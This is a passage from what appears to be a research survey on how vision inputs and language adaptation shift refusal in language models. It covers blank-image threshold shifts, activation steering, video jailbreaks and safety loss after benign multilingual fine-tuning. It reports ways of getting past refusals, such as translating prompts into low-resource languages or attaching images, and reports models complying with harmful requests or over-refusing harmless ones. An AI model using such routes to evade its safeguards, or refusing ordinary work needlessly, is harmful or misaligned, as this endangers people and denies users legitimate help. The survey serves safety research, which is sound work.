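| LLaVA-1.5 7B, VLSafe | 1.9% | 61.5% | 5.4% | 3.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B, VLSafe | 0.7% | 31.8% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| ShareGPT4V, VLSafe | 4.1% | 57.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, jailbreak prompts | 12.7% | 21.5% | 8.3% | 4.6% |
| ShareGPT4V, jailbreak prompts | 10.2% | 19.3% | 3.8% | 1.1% |

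The correction removed most of the unsafe answers with little loss of ordinary ability. LLaVA 7B's accuracy on science questions fell from 68.0% to about 66%. The correction worked best when applied to all 32 layers, which gave an unsafe rate of 4.3%, compared with 16.9% when it was applied only to layers 5 to 24. Raising α to 2 pushed the activations too far and made the model malfunction.

On the jailbreak prompts, though, LLaVA 7B and ShareGPT4V were safer after the correction than with text alone, while LLaVA 13B was not. If CMRM only returned a model to its text-only state, it should not have made any model safer than it was with text alone. CMRM may also make some models more likely to refuse in general. Liu and colleagues tested usefulness with science questions and questions about everyday photographs, which a model has little reason to refuse, so these tests would not have detected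 a rise in over-refusal.

### Unrecognised harm or missing refusal

Two later papers disagree about what the shift does to a model's recognition of harm. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* that an image makes a harmful request look safe to the model. They trained probes to separate safe from unsafe requests in LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4. The probes were about 90% accurate when captions replaced the images and about 65% accurate with the images. A probe trained on the caption versions and applied to the image versions classed about 70% of the unsafe requests as safe.

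Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, object that this kind of evidence relies on requests whose harmful part appears only in the picture, such as a question about how to "perform this activity". A model may fail to recognise that the pictured activity is fraud, so a failed probe could reflect poor understanding of the picture. The researchers instead used requests with openly harmful text. In three models, the activations formed three separable groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained a safety warning. The researchers conclude that the models recognise the harm even in requests they do not refuse.

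Their argument is the stronger one for openly harmful text, though a probe can separate harmful from harmless examples partly by subject. Zou and colleagues may still be right about harm that appears only in the picture. Both papers measure jailbreaks, which are failures to refuse harmful requests, but neither reports whether an image also changes how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound risky.

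### A blank picture in 22 settings

Zhang and colleagues tested how an attached image affects refusal in 17 open vision-language models from nine families. They ran five of the models with reasoning both off and on, which made 22 settings. In each setting, they gave the model 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding requests and 655 harmful ones from OR-Bench, first as text alone and then with a white image of 1024 by 768 pixels. No request mentioned an image. Another open model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether each answer was a refusal.

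The white picture clearly moved the refusal threshold in 17 settings (the 95% interval for the change excluded zero). The threshold became stricter in ten and looser in seven. Sixteen of the 17 changes remained clear after correcting for 22 comparisons, and a second judge model gave almost the same results. The table shows some of the settings. A positive change in c means a looser threshold.

| Setting | Harmful refused, text → blank | Harmless refused, text → blank | Change in c | Change in d′ |
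|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | 71.0% → 89.2% | 5.8% → 23.0% | −0.76 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | −0.73 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 96.9% → 98.5% | 50.3% → 77.6% | −0.52 | −0.47 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B Mixed | 87.2% → 95.4% | 56.8% → 71.9% | −0.48 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.2% → 99.1% | 87.4% → 83.9% | +0.11 (unclear) | +0.09 |
| Pixtral-12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | +0.29 | −0.75 |
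| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | +0.54 | +0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | +0.85 | +0.01 |
| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 90.7% → 71.0% | 22.9% → 3.0% | +0.95 | +0.36 |

In 14 settings, refusals changed clearly for both kinds of request, and each time both changed in the same direction, as they would if the refusal threshold had moved. Separation changed less consistently, falling in eight settings, rising in three and showing no clear change in 11.

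Pixtral-12B is an exception. With the picture attached, it refused half as many harmful requests but about the same number of harmless ones, so it became worse at telling them apart.

### LLaVA-1.5 Clean as a worked case

VLGuard, the set of image examples with refusals, comes with two versions of LLaVA-1.5 7B, one with VLGuard in its training data (Mixed) and one without it (Clean).

A test with only harmful requests would make the picture's effect on the Clean version look like a collapse. Refusals fell from 61.8% to 29.3%, the largest drop in the study. But refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 20.9% to 4.8%. With text alone, the two refusal rates convert to z-values of 0.30 and −0.81:

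$$d' = 0.30 - (-0.81) = 1.11, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.81) \approx 0.25$$

With the blank picture they convert to −0.54 and −1.66:

$$d' = -0.54 - (-1.66) = 1.12, \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.54 - 1.66) = 1.10$$

The model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones exactly as well with the image as without it, but a request had to look much more suspicious before the model refused it. If the model had still refused 20.9% of harmless requests, the same fall in refusals of harmful requests would have cut d′ to 0.27, meaning that the image had removed most of the model's ability to tell the two apart. A test with only harmful requests couldn't distinguish these two cases.

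Liu and colleagues found that attaching a blank picture raised unsafe answers from 1.9% to 56.9%, and this too may be largely a change in the threshold for refusing. Their model was closely related to the Clean model, but their requests were different, so this is not certain. It would still be a real loss of safety, because anyone can attach a blank picture and a filter for harmful images has nothing to detect. But reversing the change would probably bring back refusals of harmless requests, which Liu and colleagues didn't measure.

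Testing only on harmful requests can also make a model look better than it is. With the picture, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 90.1% to 96.8% on harmful requests, but also from 40.0% to 74.1% on harmless ones.

### Controls for content, size and length

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with an everyday photograph in place of the white picture, and again with 20 different photographs. Across the 22 settings, the changes in threshold correlated with those from the blank picture at 0.97 and 0.93. In most settings, then, it hardly mattered what an innocent picture showed. (Harmful pictures are another matter. Wei and colleagues added noise to harmful pictures and found that LLaVA gave more harmful answers the more clearly the picture showed the harm.)

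The size of the blank image also mattered little. The image input took up between 194 and 4,160 tokens, depending on the model and image size. In the 15 settings where a clear shift in refusal could be tested this way, changing the size or number of blank images never reversed the shift's direction. The smallest image usually had at least 77% of the effect of the standard one.

A picture also makes the input longer, so they replaced the picture with neutral text of the same number of tokens. In 11 of the 15 settings, the text moved the threshold much less than the picture did, or moved it in the opposite direction. In the other four, which involved Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL, the text moved it about as far as the picture did or farther. The added length could explain the whole shift in those settings.

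### Where the image acts

In a language model, a token can only be affected by what comes before it. In 19 of the 22 settings the picture came after the request, so the activations for the request were identical with and without the picture. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of these. Zhao and colleagues found the signal for harm at the last token of the request in text models. If vision-language models work the same way, the picture left that signal unchanged and altered what happened afterwards. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the model's judgement of harm changes.

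The researchers next left the picture in the input but stopped all later tokens from attending to it. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank picture | Picture blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
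| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% |
| Kimi-VL-Instruct, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% |

Blocking moved every refusal rate back towards its text-only level, although the change in Kimi-VL, which was tested on only 100 requests, could be due to chance. With blocking, MiMo-VL refused more than it did with text alone, perhaps because the hidden picture still shifted the positions of later tokens. In the Clean LLaVA, blocking restored most of the refusals of harmful requests but less than a third of the refusals of harmless ones.

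In the last test, they tried a form of steering on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct only. They calculated the average change that the blank picture made to the activations at the last input token, halfway through the network. Adding this change to 100 harmless requests with no picture raised refusals from 44 to 65. Subtracting it from the same requests with a picture lowered refusals from 81 to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. A shift at one token in one layer can therefore produce about half of the picture's effect.

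Subtracting the image shift made LLaVA refuse more but Qwen3-VL-8B refuse less. CMRM could therefore remove refusals instead of restoring them in a model that becomes stricter with images.

### The claim that text decides

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested ten vision-language models under eight image conditions and concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request, not on the image. This seems to contradict the findings above. Five of the models refused more than 90% of harmful requests under every condition. Zhang and colleagues call the conclusion incorrect.

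The disagreement comes mostly from the choice of requests, because an image can change whether a model refuses a doubtful request but has little effect on obvious cases. Li, Zhang and colleagues selected harmful requests that models usually refuse as text, and compared them with unrelated everyday questions. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the everyday questions. Adding a blank picture raised its refusals of the harmful requests by only 1.5 points, to 98.5%, but raised its refusals of OR-Bench's risky-sounding requests by 27 points.

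There were exceptions even among the obvious cases. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of the harmful requests as text but 76.9% with a harmful picture. When the researchers paired everyday questions with harmful pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 25.4%.

Their experiments inside the models support a narrower version of the claim. In each model they found between 48 and 130 neurons, out of roughly a million candidates, that drive refusals of harmful text. When they fixed these neurons at their average values for safe requests, refusals of harmful requests fell by 43 points on average across the image conditions. The same search with harmful pictures and neutral text found at most nine neurons per model, and fixing those changed refusals of harmful requests by about one point.

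Refusal evidently depends mainly on mechanisms that respond to harmful text. A blank image could still shift the refusal threshold by acting on those mechanisms, so the two findings are compatible. The neurons' importance also varied widely between models. Holding them fixed cut refusals by 87 points in Qwen3-VL-2B but by only 8 points in Qwen3.5-9B.

### One shift, different effects

Attaching an image increased refusals in ten of Zhang and colleagues' settings, which the representation gap alone can't explain. If the gap were the only cause, an image would always move a model away from the states in which it learned to refuse, and refusals would fall. The researchers can't say why some models become stricter and others looser.

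The model's architecture alone can't explain how an attached image changes refusal. The Clean and Mixed versions of LLaVA share a design, yet adding the blank picture made Clean refuse much less and Mixed refuse more. Every refusal in VLGuard comes with an image, so Mixed may have learned to refuse more when an image is present. With the same weights, InternVL3.5-8B refused less when the picture was added with reasoning off, and slightly more with reasoning on. The picture also shifted refusal in the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B by about the same amount, but in opposite directions.

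The direction of the shift inside the model also varies between models. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average image shift from five models, at three layers each, using jailbreak prompts that the models had refused as text. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B, this raised refusals from 15.9% to 61.9%, while a random change of the same size had no effect. Subtracting the shift worked better than the random change in 13 of the 15 tests. But the shifts in LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral-12B were almost at right angles to each other, and a shift taken from one model recovered practically no refusals in the other.

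No single repair was best everywhere. For Qwen2.5-VL, a plain instruction to ignore the image did better than any change to the activations.

The size of these recoveries depends heavily on how refusals are counted. The main results count stock refusal phrases at the start of an answer. When a language model judged the answers instead, the refusal rate with the image was already 81% to 95% before the shift was subtracted, and the average gain from subtracting it fell from 41 points to 8. Much of the apparent recovery was therefore probably a change from indirect refusals to direct ones.

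Refusals are easier to distinguish from answers in some models' activations than in others. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models harmless questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to abstain when unsure. They measured the activations along the direction that separates abstaining from answering. Abstentions and answers were clearly distinct in Qwen3-VL-8B, partly distinct in LLaVA-1.6 and largely mixed together in Phi-3-Vision. Subtracting the direction still reduced abstentions in all three. On one set of questions, the abstention rate fell from 32% to 9% in Qwen3-VL and from 44% to 33% in Phi-3-Vision.

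Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models could identify the answer but abstained, which is doubtful for some questions. On POPE, which asks whether an object is in the picture, the same intervention almost eliminated Qwen3-VL's abstentions. Its correct answers rose from 41% to 68%, but its wrong answers rose from 3% to 33%. The additional answers were right about half the time, as guessing would be on yes-or-no questions. The questions were harmless and the model was instructed to be cautious, so the results may not carry over to refusals of harmful requests.

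### Harmful video

Video models provide a further test because they may recognise harm that the text doesn't mention. *V-DEAL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on 5,020 samples from three safety benchmarks, using eight frames from each video. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

When the text was harmful and there was no video, the models gave harmful answers 14% of the time on average. Adding a harmful video raised this rate to 36%. When the same videos were paired with a harmless-sounding question on the same topic, the rate was 48%, and the models refused only 14% of the time. The study didn't include a blank video, so we can't tell how much of the increase from 14% to 36% came simply from having a video.

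In a separate test on 300 of the videos, 89.9% of the models' responses identified the harmful intent at least partly. Poor perception is therefore unlikely to explain most of the harmful answers, though a model asked to describe a video may detect things that it misses when answering a question about it.

Zhang, Fu and colleagues also measured how far the activations moved along a refusal direction. In all six models, a harmful video with a harmless question moved them less than harmful text did. This fits Li, Zhang and colleagues' finding that refusal responds mainly to text.

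But the measure doesn't always track refusals once a video is present. In InternVL3.5-8B, adding a harmful video to harmful text raised the average refusal score from 3.7 to 30.2, while actual refusals fell from 82.7% to 53.1%. In the blank-picture tests, the refusal signal at the last input token moved in the same direction as refusals in Qwen3-VL-8B, MiMo-VL and the Clean LLaVA, but it hardly moved in Kimi-VL and the Mixed LLaVA, even though their refusals also changed. A direction that predicts refusal for text may therefore miss part of what determines refusal when the input includes an image or video.

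## Teaching a model a new language

Teaching a model a new language can change how often it refuses requests, both in that language and in English, even though it needs no encoder and adds no new kind of input, unlike adding vision or speech.

Developers use two main methods. In continued pre-training, they train the model on plain text in the target language, often billions of words. The model may lose its chat behaviour in the process, so they have to preserve it, train it again or add it back afterwards. In instruction tuning, they train a finished chat model on requests and answers in the target language, often translated from English.

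### Refusals that were already weak

An adapted model that answers many harmful requests in Swahili may have done so before it was adapted, because many chat models never refused reliably in Swahili. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of low-resource languages, which have little available text and data. It describes a 2023 experiment in which harmful English prompts got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time after translation into low-resource languages, but less than 15% of the time after translation into languages with plenty of text. Another study in the review found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages. Neither study used models that had first been adapted to these languages. Most safety training is in English, and it doesn't carry over evenly to other languages.

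To measure a loss from adaptation, researchers therefore need to test the model on the same requests in the same language before and after.

Even then, a rise in harmful compliance can be misleading, as it was in the very small models trained on worked reasoning. A model that starts with poor Irish may give more usable harmful answers after training because its Irish has improved, even if it is just as likely to refuse.

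### Adding chat behaviour back by arithmetic

The text used in continued pre-training rarely includes requests followed by refusals. A developer can start from a base model and do all the chat training afterwards, or start from a chat model and hope that it still refuses harmful requests after the continued pre-training.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, compared both options with a third. They trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports and similar sources. Then they transferred Meta's chat training by adding and subtracting weights:

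$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{CP}} + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

θ stands for a model's weights, and CP marks the model after continued pre-training. The part in brackets is the chat vector, the amount by which Meta's chat training changed each weight. If chat training raised one weight by 0.02 and continued pre-training on Chinese text lowered it by 0.01, that weight would be 0.01 higher in the new model than in the base model.

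Adding the vector takes no further training, but it assumes that a change to one weight has much the same effect after the other weights have changed. The models must also share an architecture. When Huang and colleagues tried the method on a Mistral model with an enlarged vocabulary, they had to leave out the layers that convert tokens to and from activations, and they added only half the vector.

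The safety test used 200 prompts on each of seven topics from Safety Prompts, a Chinese benchmark, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. Some of the models had also been fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese prompts with answers from GPT-4. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on three of the topics and across all seven, and how often each model answered in Chinese.

| How the model was built | Insults | Crime | Privacy | All seven topics | Answered in Chinese |
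|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 66.0% | 37.5% | 15.5% | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 13.0% | 14.5% | 11.0% | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 13.5% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.5% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 100% |

Adding the chat vector to the fine-tuned model reduced unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4%. Fine-tuning in Chinese had evidently taught the model to answer requests, but not to refuse unsafe ones reliably.

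The second row is closest to ordinary capability adaptation because it starts from a finished chat model. Its 7.9% is far below the 21.4% of the model that never had Meta's chat training, so the effect of that training must have largely remained after the training on Chinese text and the fine-tuning. But the model that received the chat vector at the end was even safer, which suggests that some of the effect was lost.

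A separate test points the same way. Huang and colleagues gave the models about 2,200 openings of web texts, many of them highly toxic, in Chinese translation. Llama-2-Chat wrote toxic continuations 4% of the time after training on the Chinese text, compared with 1% for the base model with the chat vector added after the same training. (The paper labels these figures 0.04% and 0.01%, but they must be proportions, since 0.01% of 2,200 is less than one.)

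The size of the loss is unknown because neither comparison includes the original Llama-2-Chat, which may already have given unsafe answers to some of the Chinese prompts.

The last column of the table shows a cost of the method. Without fine-tuning, the model with the chat vector gave more than a third of its answers to the safety prompts in another language, mostly English. The problem was worse in Chinese-LLaMA, another 13-billion-parameter model that Huang and colleagues treated in the same way:

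| Chinese-LLaMA with | Unsafe answers | Answered in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full chat vector | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Half the chat vector | 16.2% | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning and full chat vector | 0.6% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuning and half the chat vector | 0.4% | 100% |

Adding the chat vector evidently makes a model more likely to answer in English as well as to refuse. Without fine-tuning, halving the vector stopped the model from answering in English but also brought back many of the unsafe answers. Only the last version was safe and consistently answered in Chinese. Huang and colleagues chose the vector's strength by trial and error and relied on automatic judges throughout.

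### Jais 3 and SEA-LION v4.8

Developers still use continued pre-training to add languages, but they use far more data and do much more training afterwards. *Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) describes six Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Each started from a finished K2 Horizon model, one of a family of open models already trained for chat and reasoning. The team continued pre-training on Arabic and English, then trained the models on example answers, and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

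Natural Arabic text made up only about 19% of the continued pre-training data, and translated or synthetic Arabic made up about 38%. To limit forgetting, the team also used replay, which means mixing in some of K2 Horizon's own earlier training data, including worked reasoning and records of multi-step tasks. The team cites Qi and colleagues' 2023 finding as one reason adapting a finished chat model is risky.

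The completed models refuse harmful requests well. The team tested them on 1,254 harmful Arabic prompts from AraSafe, which native speakers wrote in standard Arabic and several dialects, and on 300 English requests from HarmBench. The team also used all 450 prompts in XSTest, where a model scores by answering safe prompts and refusing unsafe ones.

| Model | Harmful Arabic refused | Harmful English refused | XSTest accuracy |
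|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 91.1% |
| Jais 2 70B | 88.1% | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| Jais 3 0.9B | 92.4% | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| Jais 3 7B | 92.4% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| Jais 3 32B | 93.1% | 97.5% | 92.7% |
| Jais 3 375B | 93.5% | 98.0% | 93.6% |

A model that refused everything would score only 44% on XSTest, so the high refusal rates in English don't come from refusing indiscriminately. The Arabic results lack such a check because the team left out AraSafe's safe prompts. Another Arabic test covers politically sensitive topics, and most Jais 3 models scored above 98% on every part of it. On its political questions, though, an answer counts as safe if it declines to take a side, so refusing can raise a model's score.

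The safety results don't include K2 Horizon, the model from which Jais 3 was adapted. Jais 2 can't replace it as the baseline because it is an older family that its developers trained from scratch. Jais 3 shows that a model can refuse harmful requests reliably after a large language adaptation, but K2 Horizon may have refused more or fewer of them.

SEA-LION v4.8, a 2026 family of models for Southeast Asian languages, has been compared with the Nvidia Nemotron 3 models it came from. AI Singapore, which developed it, continued pre-training on up to 150 billion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as in the Llama 2 experiment. It then trained the models on example answers and on a stronger teacher model's corrections of the models' own replies, and merged each model's weights with those of an Nvidia model.

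The safety scores, however, measure whether a model can identify unsafe or culturally inappropriate prompts and answers, not whether it refuses. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 0 | 65.6 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Burmese | 0 | 10.2 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 |
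| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 |

The largest gains were in languages that the original model handled badly. The original scored only 17.9 for general understanding of Tamil, against 80.0 after adaptation, so it probably failed to recognise harm in Tamil because it barely understood the language. Scores for recognising harm fell somewhat in Indonesian and Filipino, where the original was already fairly good. The 30-billion-parameter version also had mixed results. Compared with Nemotron 3 Nano, it gained 8 points in Vietnamese but lost 8 in Indonesian and 11 in Thai. A model can recognise harm and still answer, as the reasoning models did, so even the gain in Tamil may not mean that the model refuses more harmful requests.

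### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

The effect of instruction tuning is easier to isolate, because researchers can train copies of one chat model on the same examples in different languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* with six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters), two each from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

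Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 1,000 everyday requests and answers modelled on those in Dolly, and the researchers checked by hand that none concerned safety. Gemini then translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The researchers used LoRA to train each of the six models separately in English and each of these eight languages, running each of three random seeds for one pass and for three passes through the data. This produced 324 trained models, and the six originals and 27 runs with other settings bring the total to 357.

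A thousand examples are too few to teach a model a new language. All six models already supported all nine languages, according to their developers, so the training adjusted an existing ability.

Each trained model then answered the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, both in English and in the language it was trained on. Native speakers checked every translated request and rewrote the inaccurate ones. A translation model translated the answers into English for the judge.

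After one pass through the data, the results varied by model, training language and test language. Harmful compliance rose sharply in Gemma-3-1B on both tests after training in any language except Irish. In one example, the model refused an English request for bomb-making instructions before training and after training in English, but answered it after training in Portuguese. Both Llama models became more compliant in English after training in any language, but their results in the training language were mixed. In the smallest Qwen model, compliance fell on both tests after training in any language except Chinese.

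Gemma-3-4B is the clearest example of how testing only in English can make a model seem safer when it has become less safe in another language. After training in languages other than English, it complied with far more harmful requests in those languages, but generally with fewer in English. After training in Portuguese, for example, it answered four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original model. Training in English hardly changed it.

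### How much the training settings matter

LoRA adds the product of its two small trained matrices, A and B, to each weight matrix W that it adapts:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The ratio α/r sets how strongly the addition affects the model. Hawkins and colleagues mostly used a ratio of 8, which they say lets the model change a lot, and repeated some runs with a ratio of 2. The table shows harmful compliance in the three smallest models.

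| Model and training language | English test, before | English, ratio 2 | English, ratio 8 | Training-language test, before | Training language, ratio 2 | Training language, ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B, English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| Gemma-3-1B, Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% | 17.7% | 42.5% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% | 16.6% | 43.3% | 42.0% |
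| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 34.5% | 35.0% | 38.4% | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Portuguese | 34.5% | 42.1% | 49.5% | 13.2% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Hindi | 34.5% | 43.0% | 50.5% | 23.0% | 25.3% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, English | 83.2% | 66.8% | 69.8% | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Portuguese | 83.2% | 68.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 47.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Hindi | 83.2% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 42.3% | 12.6% | 4.8% |

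Gentler training still changed compliance in most cases, but often by much less. After training in Portuguese, Gemma's compliance on the English test rose by 42 points at the stronger setting and by under 7 at the gentler one. The paper calls the change significant in every model even at the gentler setting. That is hard to accept for Llama after English training, because its compliance rate rose only from 34.5% to 35.0%, about two more requests out of 440.

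Training Llama-3.2-1B on the same content damaged its English refusals more when the content was in Portuguese or Hindi than when it was in English.

Hawkins and colleagues conclude that training in other languages amplifies the effect of training in English, whether that effect is to raise or lower compliance. They divided each model's compliance after training by its compliance before. In two-thirds of cases, this ratio was higher for a model tested in its own training language than for the English-trained model tested in English.

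But the two-thirds figure overstates the evidence for amplification, because models usually started from a lower rate of harmful compliance in other languages than in English, and a low starting point inflates a ratio. Gemma-3-1B's harmful compliance rose 2.5-fold on the Hindi test after Hindi training and 2.2-fold on the English test after English training, but the Hindi rise was smaller in percentage points (25 against 35). Portuguese training had a larger effect than English training by either measure.

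More passes through the data didn't generally make the models less safe. On the English test, three passes gave similar results to one. On the tests in other languages, compliance often fell with longer training, and after five passes it was frequently zero. The researchers think the models had stopped working properly by then.

### Lost refusals or better language skills

Before training, most of the models complied with fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English, despite the finding that refusals are weaker outside English. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that the small models wrote poorly in these languages. If so, the low rates reflect failed answers rather than refusals, and some of the later rise in compliance could come from the models' improved command of, say, Portuguese.

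One result supports this for the smallest Gemma and Llama models. Their compliance on the training-language test rose more in languages that are common online than in rare ones, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. A model would be more likely to produce a usable answer in Spanish than in Irish. But each correlation covers only nine languages, and these two were the only significant results out of 12.

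Better language skills can't be the whole explanation, because refusals also became less common in English. After Gemma-3-1B was trained on Hindi examples, its compliance with English requests rose from 30.2% to 76.8%, and it could already write English well enough to answer them before that training.

The researchers also used a shortened version of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to check whether compliance followed general ability. They found no consistent pattern. Versions of Gemma-3-1B that complied more also scored higher, as did those of Llama-3.2-3B, though less clearly. In Llama-3.2-1B, compliance rose while ability fell. In the other three models, compliance mostly fell while ability held steady or improved. A developer therefore can't use an ordinary ability test to tell whether refusals have changed.

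After Gemma-3-1B was adapted to a new language, its compliance with harmful requests rose sharply, while its compliance with harmless requests from Alpaca hardly changed. The original model rarely refused such everyday requests, however, so they can't show whether adaptation made the model less inclined to refuse in general or worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In Qwen3-0.6B, compliance fell for both kinds of request. Hawkins and colleagues read this as a sign that the model was breaking down, so its drop from 42.3% to 4.8% in Hindi probably does not mean it became safer. The original model already complied with 83.2% of the harmful English requests, so it had little safety to lose. Qwen3-4B showed a similar pattern after training in Irish, Portuguese and Spanish.

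Translation quality may have affected the results in some languages. Reviewers judged 17% of a sample of the Irish training examples inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language. When answers were translated back into English, 74% of a sample was accurate for Irish and Tagalog, compared with more than 90% for every other language, so the results for these two languages are the least trustworthy.

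### Larger models

Hawkins and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with Qwen models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, training each in English and in Hindi at the gentler setting. Both Qwen models were more compliant than Llama before training and became less compliant after it, as the smaller Qwen models had. Llama-3.1-8B became more compliant on the English test, and more so after training in English than in Hindi, the reverse of the pattern in the 1-billion-parameter Llama.

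The direction of the change seems to depend on the model family and to persist at larger sizes, at least for Llama and Qwen. The idea that other languages do more damage than English holds up less well. This was a small check with two training languages, and the largest model was far smaller than the leading chat models of 2026.

### Movement inside the models

To see what the training had changed, Hawkins and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of 44 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 44 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, all in English. At each layer ℓ, they subtracted the average for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, and compared the result before and after training:

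$$v_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_\ell^{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \Delta v_\ell = v_\ell^{\text{after}} - v_\ell^{\text{before}}$$

Their "safety direction", v, compares harmful requests with harmless ones rather than refusals with answers, so under Zhao and colleagues' distinction it is closer to a harmfulness direction. They took Δv from a layer about four-fifths of the way through each network, reduced it to two dimensions that kept 65% to 78% of the variation, and measured its length. A longer Δv means that training has shifted the model's distinction between the two kinds of request more.

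In four of the six models, behaviour tended to change more after small movements than after large ones, roughly the opposite of what would be expected if that movement caused the loss of refusals. Compliance in both Llama models rose most after small movements and stayed nearer its original rate after large ones. Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B refused more often when the movement was small, and returned towards their original rates when it was large. The other two models showed no consistent relationship.

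Five of the six models moved furthest when trained in English, yet this training often changed compliance the least. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that training in other languages moves a model a short way into a region where its response to English requests is uncertain, and that each design then defaults to either answering or refusing.

That is one possible reading, but the analysis can't establish it. There were only nine training languages, and the English-trained versions consistently differed from the rest, so the trend within a model may be due in large part to that difference. All the test requests were in English, which English training would naturally affect most. The length of Δv also has no sign, so it can't show whether harmful and harmless requests moved closer together or further apart. The measurement shows that a large internal change can leave refusals nearly intact, which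 is a reason not to use the amount of movement as a measure of damage.

### New and invented languages

Attackers could already get round refusals by writing in a low-resource language or by mixing languages in one prompt. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) tested whether learning a new language could also weaken a model's safety. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, it found that fine-tuning safety-trained models on new or synthetic languages can degrade their safety even when all the data are benign.

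A synthetic language is a useful case because it can't have been in the model's pre-training data. If a model refuses less often in English after learning one, better English is unlikely to be the reason. Lemofouet and colleagues suggest that learning to map a new language onto familiar meanings interferes with earlier safety training, and they warn developers who adapt models to African languages to recheck safety afterwards. The interference isn't inevitable, since Gemma-3-4B's English refusals became stronger.

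### Training on refusals in many languages

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tested an obvious remedy for weak refusals in some languages, which is to train the model on refusals in those languages. Three chat models learned to imitate o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages from a safety dataset called XSafety. The training was meant to make the models safer, but they became less safe. These data are not benign, because the prompts include harmful requests.

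The test was MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe or invalid, and the table shows the share labelled unsafe. The low-resource languages are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

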